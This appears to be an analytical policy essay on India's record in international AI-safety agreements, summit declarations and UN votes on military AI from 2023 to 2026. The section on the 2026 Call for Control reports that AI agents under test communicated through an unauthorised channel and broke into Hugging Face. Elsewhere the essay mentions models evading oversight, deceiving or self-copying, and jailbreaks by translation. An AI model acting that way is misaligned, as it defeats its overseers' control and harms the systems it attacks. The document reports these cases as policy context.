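The leaders wrote mostly in generalities. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, and they noted the voluntary promises that 16 companies had just made. The ministers raised specific concerns about models that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. India and 26 other countries accepted in 2024 that a model able to copy itself, which sceptics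 often treat as science fiction, could pose a severe risk.

The ministers also recognised that governments have a role in setting up domestic frameworks to manage frontier risks, and in promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed in their countries. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe if developers took no precautions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first agreement to develop shared thresholds, and said that countries aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit. That summit was held in Paris, and its closing statement contained no thresholds.

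The commitment to frameworks covered only models that are "commercially or publicly available", so it excluded military systems. That limit probably suited India, which had insisted on a similar division between civilian and military programmes in its nuclear agreement with the United States.

The Ministerial Statement gives little support to the criticism that Seoul's broader agenda diluted the focus on safety. Ministers devoted six paragraphs to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity, and the safety paragraphs are the most specific. They also went further on development than Bletchley had, agreeing that countries should share AI's benefits equitably and that joint research and training should help developing countries to design and build AI as well as use it. India would have acted as a bridge if its negotiators had written the development paragraphs and used them to bring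 others in, but nothing public shows who wrote them.

India helped to describe AI's dangers at the summit, but it missed the more practical leaders' session and so had no part in the smaller group's plans to measure them. In the annex, the ten countries in that group set out their ambition for an international network on safety science, whose members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and build evaluations together. The ministers planned more loosely to share good practice and test data through safety institutes or "other relevant institutions".

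The list of countries had also changed since Bletchley, with Mexico and New Zealand added and China, Brazil and Ireland absent. The UK government recorded that Chinese officials took part in the Seoul discussions, but China did not sign the resulting text. India therefore accepted language on loss of control that China, for whatever reason, did not. A government that wanted to resist restraint could easily have declined to sign too.

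### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had begun communicating through a channel they were not supposed to use, and that about 700 took part in the attack. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York, where leaders were gathering for the UN General Assembly.

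The full text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

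Governments at Bletchley and Seoul had encouraged testing, but these leaders wanted it to be compulsory. The Call is only an appeal, and it does not specify who would make testing mandatory or what would happen to a company that refused.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries were at the launch, none of them from India. Most of the countries were European, but the group also included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed India among the big AI powers that had not signed, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan. France joined on 23 September, and by 25 September Norway's list had grown to 26 countries. Perspektif named several countries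 missing from the longer list but did not mention India. The Call remains open, so India may have joined since, but an Indian signature would probably have made news.

No Indian official seems to have given a reason for not signing, and India may not have had a strong one. Finland and Norway may not have approached India, or may have done so too late for its government to approve the wording. The 26 countries that signed are only about an eighth of the UN's members. A scheduling conflict is less likely, because foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was at the UN that week.

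A lack of development language doesn't explain India's absence well either. The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they wanted countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Jaishankar made nearly the same point on 22 September when he warned that AI must not create new divides, as Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported. The Call doesn't offer chips or models, so India could reasonably have wanted more, but the leaders of Kenya and South Africa found the terms good enough to sign.

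The proposed institution is the part of the Call most likely to trouble Indian officials. Unlike the ministers' statement in Seoul, the Call is not limited to models on public or commercial release. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also named deadly attacks by AI-directed weapons among the risks that concerned him, in an interview that Perspektif summarised. A government that wants its military programmes left alone might be wary of helping design a body with verification powers. This is conjecture, though, and the signatories asked UN members only to explore the idea.

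On 26 September, Jaishankar told the General Assembly that countries should be free to create their own models in line with national priorities, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). This is another possible clue, as it might reflect unease about outside rules, but it is also compatible with the Call, because a country can be free to build a model and still have to test it.

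India's relationship with the United States may also have mattered. The United States had not signed, and India had spent part of the summer seeking assurances that it would keep its access to American models. But Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed even though they also rely on American AI.

The list of signatories weakens the argument that India matters as a bridge to other countries. South Africa and Kazakhstan had not been parties to the Bletchley or Seoul texts, yet both backed the Call, the most demanding appeal so far, without India going first. Finland and Norway evidently did some of the bridging themselves. Other countries may be harder to persuade. Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico had all agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but none was among the Call's first signatories. If India endorsed the Call and several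 of them followed, that would be strong evidence that India can act as a bridge.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some of them by video, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. The Élysée calls the text they produced the Paris Call (*Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the Paris Declaration (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It is separate from the statement of the February 2025 Paris summit, which India did sign.

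Companies signed this text alongside governments, and both used the word "commit". They agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides agreed to share information about serious incidents.

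The declaration also gives companies wide discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing practices. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The parties set no shared limits on risk, although nearly two years earlier the ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on thresholds.

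Neither the Dutch government nor Stanciuc counted India among the signatories. The Dutch government listed nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc had counted ten companies and six countries, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

Little can be inferred from India's absence from such a small group. Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, which had asked for mandatory testing seven weeks earlier, were also missing from the Paris list. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but did not sign the declaration. It is unclear whether Macron invited India.

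India's absence from both texts is slightly more informative. Of the six big AI powers that had not signed the Call on 22 September, France joined it the next day, and Britain and Japan signed in Paris in November, so their absence in September was not a refusal. The other three are the United States, China and India, and each new text that India does not sign makes it harder to attribute its absence to timing.

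The Paris text contains less on development than the Call does. The parties want advanced AI to be "widely available to all" and hope to make evaluation methods more accessible across regions, but they don't mention building capacity in poorer countries. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed despite this omission. In one passage, developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping safeguards from downloadable models, but agree to preserve the benefits of releasing models in that form. This balance bears on India's interests because Sarvam's business depends on such models.

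India was willing to sign AI texts that month. A week after the Paris meeting, it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration concerned access to the materials and chips for AI, in which India has a more direct stake than in the testing of models it doesn't build.

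### India's votes on military AI

The UN handles military AI separately from civilian AI, and India's record on military AI is longer. Most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose parties decide by consensus. Since 2023, Austria and other countries have also raised the subject in the General Assembly, which can act by majority vote.

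India voted against the first of those resolutions in December 2023. The General Assembly adopted it by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, Mali and Russia cast the other votes against. India argued that the subject belonged in Geneva and that a parallel process would undermine the talks there. India also has a veto in Geneva, and its diplomats had reason to remember that supporters of the nuclear test ban treaty got round an Indian veto there in 1996 by taking the treaty to the General Assembly.

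A year later only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a similar resolution, so India had dropped its outright opposition. The third resolution passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the countries that voted against or abstained. India is not among them, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. It more likely voted in favour, because 164 of the 180 members that neither opposed the resolution nor abstained supported it.

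Changes in the resolutions may explain India's shift better than any change in its view of the weapons. In 2024 the Assembly ordered two days of talks in New York. In 2025 it asked the Geneva group, India's preferred forum, to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, and only encouraged further exchanges elsewhere. India does not seem to have been following Washington, since the United States moved the other way, from supporting the 2024 resolution to opposing the 2025 one.

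In December 2025 the Assembly also voted on a broader resolution on military uses of AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. India again neither voted against the resolution nor abstained. Bruun and colleagues list Pakistan, but not India, among the main co-sponsors.

India's positions in the Geneva talks are more informative than its votes, because states use the talks to argue over what any future rules would cover. India, Japan and Singapore want to define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target. Most other states think selecting a target already includes identifying it, and worry that a separate test would narrow the rules. India and its allies on this point reply that a definition without identification could cover guided missiles, which many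 armies already own.

India and Israel also had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states accepted as a compromise. They questioned whether it would require such control at every stage of designing, deploying and using a weapon. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument. The 42 included Pakistan, Nigeria, Kazakhstan and Sierra Leone, but not India.

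India did not endorse the outcomes of the first two summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Its position on the outcome of the third, in February 2026, is unclear.

Rules on weapons are separate from restraint on frontier models, and a country could reasonably want strict tests for commercial AI while leaving its army free to use AI as it chooses. Still, India's record on military AI fits the pattern of its nuclear diplomacy. India bargained over what the rules should cover and where they should be negotiated, and said little about development. Developing countries such as Brazil and Nigeria wanted to move towards new rules faster than India did, so India was not speaking for them on this issue.

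### How much a signature reveals

| Text | Strength of obligation | India's position |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No legal force; each country sets its own policy | Joined |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Plans for some governments to test models and share results | Outside the group |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | Stated intent to cooperate on safety science | Outside the group |
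| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Plans for national frameworks and shared thresholds | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Appeal for mandatory testing and a possible international body | Absent at launch; no known endorsement since |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Political commitments on evaluation, incidents and shutdown | Not on the published list |
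| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023–2025 | Recommendations to states | Against in 2023; neither against nor abstaining in 2025 |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Recommendations, and a decision to hold talks | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Military AI summit texts, 2023 and 2024 | Voluntary principles | Did not endorse |

It is unclear from the table whether India avoids demanding texts on frontier AI, because those texts also came from smaller groups of countries. Finland, Norway and France assembled countries that were willing to sign, whereas Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' meeting and the two later summits were broad gatherings whose hosts wanted as many signatures as possible. India did sign the mild statements of the 2025 Paris summit and its own summit in New Delhi, which would fit a preference for milder texts.

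The two leaders' texts of 2023 and 2024 help to separate these explanations. Both required little, and India was missing from both, apparently because it was not part of the group. So India's absences may have as much to do with who organised a text as with how strong it was. The Call fits this explanation least well, since any leader can still endorse it.

The direct burden of compliance is also a poor explanation, since India has no frontier developer to protect from the testing and shutdown duties in the 2026 texts. Any burden on India would be diplomatic or would come later. Without such a developer, India was mostly agreeing at Bletchley and Seoul that other countries' companies should be careful, so its signatures there are weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself.

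Signatures on non-binding texts are mainly useful as a record of what a government has conceded. India agreed in 2023 that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 that a model's ability to evade human oversight could be a severe risk. An Indian official who now dismissed those dangers as a pretext for holding poorer countries back would be contradicting India's own position, and other governments could point that out. India could still object that particular safety proposals are meant to hold poorer countries back, because a government can believe a danger is real and still distrust the people proposing the remedy.

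India will soon have to take a position in a broader forum, the G20. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the group, as Stanciuc reported in September. India is a member, as are the United States, China, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so its choice there can't be explained by who was invited.

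## What India did with the Paris and New Delhi summits

India co-hosted the Paris summit with France in February 2025 and hosted the New Delhi summit alone a year later. A host chooses the themes, picks the working group leaders and writes the first draft, so its choices can reveal more than a guest's decision to sign. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which never uses the word "safety". Critics think India diluted the agenda that began at Bletchley. The opposing view is that the United States and Britain had already moved away from that agenda by the Paris summit, and that India got everyone to sign the same text again.

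### Paris, February 2025

India co-chaired the Paris summit, which gave it more prominence than control. France organised the event, and Modi called for common standards at the leaders' session, which he chaired with Macron. It is unclear how much of the closing statement Indian officials wrote.

The main text of the Paris summit was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, and manage AI's effects on jobs and energy use. They praised the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the promises companies had made there, but added no new ones. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted the references to AI safety in each summit's main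 text and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count is crude because it ignores what each reference commits anyone to, but it shows that most of the fall came before India hosted a summit.

India was one of 61 countries, including China and France, that signed the Paris statement, according to The Wire. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the statement was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, argued in his speech for talking about AI's opportunities instead, and warned that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation.

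Both governments then renamed the institutes they had founded to test frontier models. Days after the summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues describe how the institutes' work shifted towards national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The organisers at Bletchley had worried about those dangers too, so the two governments had not abandoned the subject, although they no longer called it safety and the United States no longer wanted an international agreement about it.

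### Themes, chairs and dates

India organised its summit around three "sutras" (Sanskrit for threads): people, planet and progress. The summit also had seven "chakras" (wheels), each with a working group, covering skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, energy and efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. One of the seven groups therefore dealt with safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley.

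India's organisers chose this framework before governments began to negotiate the declaration. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* covers a meeting held to provide ideas for the groups' first drafts. According to the report, the priority was to make AI work for people such as teachers, farmers and health workers. In *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, Nachiappan also identifies a more defensive motive. In his reading, India wanted to move the discussion away from a narrow focus on safety, and stressed access partly as a hedge against rules written by rich countries. It hoped to influence global norms without committing itself to a binding regime.

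Brazil and Japan co-chaired the safety group, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a presentation by the advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil. Japan was a serious choice because it had started the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Brazil, according to the same presentation, was trying to widen the discussion of safety to include development and sovereignty, so India was not alone in pressing to redefine the subject. India probably did not want to sideline safety, since it gave the subject a working group and made Japan a co-chair. But it reserved its own political influence for other themes.

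The group prepared a guidance note on AI governance and an open collection of tools for testing AI systems. Data Privacy Brasil calls the collection the AI Safety Commons, as do Singh and colleagues, who say the group proposed it under that name. It appears in the declaration as the Trusted AI Commons. Someone evidently removed "safety" from the name, which is one of the few visible traces of the editing. Officials had used the word freely during the preparations. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, the announcement of an official working-group event in Chennai in December 2025, lists "operationalizing AI safety" among the event's aims.

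The New Delhi summit was as much a trade fair as a negotiation. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000, and companies used the week to announce very large investments. The dates coincided with Chinese New Year, and China was "all but absent" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Nothing indicates that India chose the week to keep China away, but the timing suggests that an understanding between the two leading AI powers was not its first aim.

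### The New Delhi Declaration beside Bletchley

Governments had finished the text before the summit opened on 16 February. The European Commission was preparing to enter talks in mid-January, according to a Council item listed by the Austrian Parliament (2026). The revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the final wording on security and differs elsewhere only in small corrections. India held back publication until 21 February, and its government said this was to gather more signatures. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that on 20 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, would not discuss the contents but said that more than 70 parties had signed and that he hoped to pass 80.

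The declaration has seven pillars, which correspond to the seven working groups. India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes the full text.

| Pillar | What the endorsers agreed | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | All countries need affordable access to AI resources | A charter on spreading access |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of AI, including open-source AI, can help development | A collection of successful uses |
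| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy all matter | The Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note |
| Science | More research infrastructure would help scientists use AI | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging methods |
| Human capital | People need AI skills and retraining | Principles on retraining and a workforce playbook |
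| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI systems should use less energy | Principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

None of this is binding. The endorsers mostly "recognize" or "take note of" these products, and describe nearly all of them as voluntary. India therefore got weak language on its own development priorities as well as on safety. For instance, the charter on access, as the declaration describes it, includes no promise of money or chips, and Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

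The security pillar is the only one that overlaps much with the Bletchley Declaration:

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm could be serious or even catastrophic | No harm described; "potential security aspects" need more study |
| Causes | Deliberate misuse, and models escaping human control | None named |
| Systems | Frontier models above all | AI systems in general |
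| Responsibility | Strongest for companies building unusually powerful models | No particular group; industry should lead voluntary measures |
| Testing | Developers should test, and governments should build the means to evaluate | Tools and benchmarks that anyone may adapt |
| Thresholds | None | None |
| National rules | Each country decides according to its circumstances | "Appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |

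Neither the Bletchley text nor the New Delhi text put a legal duty on governments or companies, so New Delhi removed no legal restraint. The Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds had already lapsed in Paris. The main loss was the description of the danger. At Bletchley, governments agreed on what could go wrong and whose systems were most likely to cause it, and later negotiators could hold them to that. The New Delhi endorsers made no comparable admission, but they did not retract what they had said in 2023.

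The change from "safe" to "secure" also matters. Security usually means protecting a system from attackers or a country from enemies, so it covers somebody stealing a model or using it to build a weapon. It less obviously covers a model that acts against its developer's intentions without being attacked, which was half of the worry at Bletchley. The endorsers also called for "robust" AI, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) cites that passage as a sign that safety still played a part, but this reads a lot into one adjective.

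### Who endorsed the declaration

Published totals differ because countries kept joining and because some writers counted organisations as countries. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text when it was released. The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) includes them in the "88 countries" of its headline. Bangladesh seems to have joined next, since it appears on the list of 89 in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, and Colombia brought it to 92, the Ministry of External Affairs' current figure. That total includes the two organisations, so 90 countries have endorsed the declaration.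 Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

The New Delhi declaration drew impressively broad support. All of the G7 endorsed it, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. It had more endorsements than any earlier text in the summit series, and Britain and the United States joined after refusing to sign in Paris.

The list is weaker evidence that India leads the Global South. It includes all 27 members of the European Union but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam and Argentina are missing. Some of them may not have sent anyone with authority to sign, and Pakistan probably had its own reasons for avoiding an Indian declaration. South Africa, Bahrain and Türkiye did not endorse India's undemanding text, but all three backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing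 seven months later, so they were not put off by strong safety language.

### What the text leaves out

The Indian organisers needed wording that both Washington and Beijing would accept. No draft from before 10 February has surfaced, so it is mostly impossible to distinguish what negotiators cut from what India never included. The finished text allows some inference because it omits "governance", "regulation", "climate" and "human rights" as well as "safety" and "risk". It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement.

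These gaps fit American objections much better than Chinese ones. China had accepted the Bletchley language on catastrophic harm and signed the Paris statement, but did not sign in Seoul. The US government disliked nearly everything on the list. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, told the summit that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucratic control.

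It is less certain that the Americans would have refused all mention of safety. Brookings notes that an April 2025 directive from the White House budget office tells federal agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The Americans might have accepted a short clause on safe AI, and India may not have tried hard to keep one.

Britain's signature is also puzzling, because Britain had wanted more on national security in Paris but accepted a text in New Delhi that only calls for a deeper understanding of security. Perhaps British officials cared less about the wording than they had said, or no longer wanted to be seen refusing.

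Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, said American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", Khaleej Times reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Brookings saw some promise in that support, because the American government opposes formal global rules but had at least endorsed voluntary cooperation. Both may be right. American officials would probably sign something voluntary again, but their signature on this text is weak evidence of what else they would accept.

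Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent campaigner for AI safety, called the declaration's commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was that there were any at all (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). He wanted countries to build on them with binding law.

### The American speech

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the delegates on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the summits' shift in focus from safety to action and then to impact, but suspected that the change was largely cosmetic. He complained that the UN's new dialogue on AI governance maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He wanted national rules, preferably specific to each use of AI.

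He also made an argument that people usually direct at the United States. He said that policy focused on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". This is the version of the containment objection that concerns effects rather than intentions, and it came from the country with most of the leading AI companies. The United States did more to spread the objection in New Delhi than India's declaration did, so an amplifier, in the sense used here, need not be a developing country.

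Kratsios was promoting American exports, which is a reason to discount the argument. He told delegates that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that they should adopt the best available technology now, by which he meant American technology. He announced financing for poorer countries that import it, a scheme to include their own leading companies in American export packages, and a corps of technical volunteers. For a poor country, this was a more concrete offer than anything in the declaration, and he did not ask countries to test or limit anything in return.

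Kratsios's speech cannot have changed the declaration, which was already finished. American negotiators had presumably expressed the same views earlier. India also had its own reasons to keep the Americans content, since it joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping, on the day he spoke.

### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, lists 11 signatories, seven of them foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Singh and colleagues put the total at 13.

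The companies voluntarily promised to do two things. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their models, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The second was to improve how they evaluate models in different languages and cultural settings. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw introduced these as two commitments but then listed four, the last two of which were variations on the second.

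Fortune (2026) called the two pledges "a pair of safety commitments", but only the second concerns safety, and only in part. Safeguards that work in English can fail in a language with little training data, and researchers have got models to answer dangerous requests simply by translating them. Testing in Hindi, Tamil or Swahili could therefore find real weaknesses. The consultancy DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), describes the pledge as extending safety testing to more languages. But a company could also keep the pledge by checking whether its model gives good farming advice in Marathi. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the pledge the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it.

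The first promise cost the largest companies little. Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun publishing studies of how people use their models in 2025.

Neither promise deals with severe risks, which were the subject of the companies' commitments in Seoul. The omission did not weaken the commitments of the seven foreign signatories in New Delhi, since all of them had signed in Seoul and those commitments remain in place. The Indian companies had not signed in Seoul. As host, India could have asked its own developers to accept the Seoul terms along with the new ones. This would have required almost nothing of them, since none was near the frontier, and it would have shown other trailing countries that safety duties need not hold them back. The omission may matter more in a few years, as Sarvam is planning a far larger model.

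### Safety work outside the declaration

People at the summit discussed frontier safety a good deal, but mostly at events the Indian government did not run. A few hours after Vaishnaw's announcement, AI Safety Connect and DGA Group brought company leaders and officials together at a Delhi hotel to discuss the industry's part in setting safety standards. It was the second of AI Safety Connect's three events that week. Duddilla Sridhar Babu, a minister in the Indian state of Telangana, rejected the idea that the Global South was waiting for others to write its standards. "We are writing them here, in real time," he said, as quoted in *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*.

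Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also presented the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries. It covers dangerous capabilities, thresholds and promises to act if a model crosses them, all of which the declaration omits. The endorsers did not mention the report. India hosted these discussions without adopting their conclusions, so they show its willingness to allow them more than they show its priorities.

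A new research network had more official support. Fifteen institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched what The Asia Group calls the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. It appears to be the network described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, which reports that Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission spoke in support of it. He said that people already agreed on the need for safe AI, and that the difficulty was building the tools and benchmarks to deal with known risks.

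The network's first five projects are multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for governments buying AI, evaluation methods, and a study of AI systems that give health information. They address harms that people in poorer countries are likely to meet soon, rather than weapons or loss of control, but they would train researchers who could later test for other risks. Paying to help smaller countries test foreign models would be one of the clearest signs of a bridge, and the network could become an example of this if India funds it and the partners get access to the models.

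Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, objected that the safety theme relied too much on technical tools. It argued that countries also need laws and institutions to act on test results.

The best evidence of delivery so far is the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, which the two prime ministers issued later in 2026 and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They endorsed the principles in the safety group's guidance note and encouraged institutions in both countries to "explore cooperation" through the Trusted AI Commons. This diplomatic follow-up does not test how either works in practice. It is unclear whether anyone outside the founding institutions uses the Commons or the network's benchmarks yet. The companies have until the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva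 in 2027, to publish the usage findings they promised.

### Did India dilute the safety agenda?

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the charge. References to safety had already fallen by more than half in Paris, and the United States and Britain had refused to sign even that text. Both had also renamed their AI safety institutes before India's preparations were far advanced. India could not have brought all the Bletchley governments back to the Bletchley wording in February 2026, because the American government no longer believed in it.

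As co-chair, India shares some responsibility for the Paris summit, though France probably had more say over the text. India's responsibility for the New Delhi summit is much clearer. The organisers chose impact as the theme before negotiators started on the declaration, so American pressure over the wording cannot explain why safety was one of seven subjects. At most, it explains why the one remaining passage on safety contained so little.

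The case for India is that it held a wide group together. Singh and colleagues take the return of Britain and the United States as a sign that India balanced different approaches to AI. Their institution, Carnegie India, was not a detached observer because it advised one of the working groups, but India's achievement was real. Few forums can get both the United States and China to sign up, and this one may be useful if the two countries' views on risk converge.

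India kept a group together in New Delhi, but this did not amount to acting as a bridge, because there was no restraint for reluctant countries to accept. Nobody asked the endorsers for anything that might have provoked the containment objection, so they did not have to overcome it.

India put its ideas on access into a separate charter, which 25 countries and organisations endorsed and the rest only took note of. It could have offered a second optional text, on frontier risks, without endangering the main declaration. Finland, Norway and France later found enough countries, including several developing ones, willing to support texts of that kind. Their task was easier because the Hugging Face break-in in July had made the danger more vivid, but Britain, Japan, Canada and much of Europe would probably have signed something in February too. The lack of an optional safety text is the best evidence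 from India's time as host that frontier risk was not among its priorities.

A host's preferences are easiest to see in early, optional choices like these, which don't need everyone's agreement. The final wording is a poor guide because it mostly reflects what the most reluctant important participant would accept. It is also impossible to tell from the agenda whether India disliked safety language or just cared more about American support and a long list of signatories. An early Indian draft would help settle this, particularly if it contained a paragraph on frontier risk that others had removed.

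The joint statement with Japan is the next best evidence of India's own position, since India had only one partner to satisfy. Modi and the Japanese prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, agreed to cooperate on evaluating models and assessing their capabilities. They recognised that frontier models have advanced cyber capabilities that people could misuse. They also accepted that developers might control the release of such models, provided that the controls took account of "the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". Japan may have proposed much of this, and India had by then lost access to an American model. But India evidently has no fixed objection to discussing frontier risk, or even to limits on release, so long as it is among those who get access.

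The leaders did not say who else would count as a responsible partner. If the term covers Kenya and Indonesia as well as India and Japan, the formula could help bring developing countries into an agreement. If it covers only a few trusted states, India will have obtained another exception, as it did from the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008. The Geneva summit will be a good place to find out, because India will attend as a guest and will no longer need other countries to sign.

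## How Indian officials argue from development

Indian ministers and diplomats have made the development claim in most of their major speeches on AI since 2025, but they rarely say what would satisfy it. The claim combines at least four demands. Access means governments and companies should share compute, models and data. Voice means developing countries should help write the rules. Non-discrimination means no rule should sort states into permanent classes. Sequence means poorer countries should build capacity first and take on duties later. A government could win any one of these without the others, and each would affect strict testing of frontier models quite differently.

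### What the officials said

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, represented India at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. IndiaAI (2023), a government website, quotes him as saying that AI should follow principles of "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms", which is the language of internet regulation. He took part in a round table on frontier risks but talked mainly about harm to users and AI in public services. In the government's account, he did not ask for chips, models or lighter obligations on anyone's behalf.

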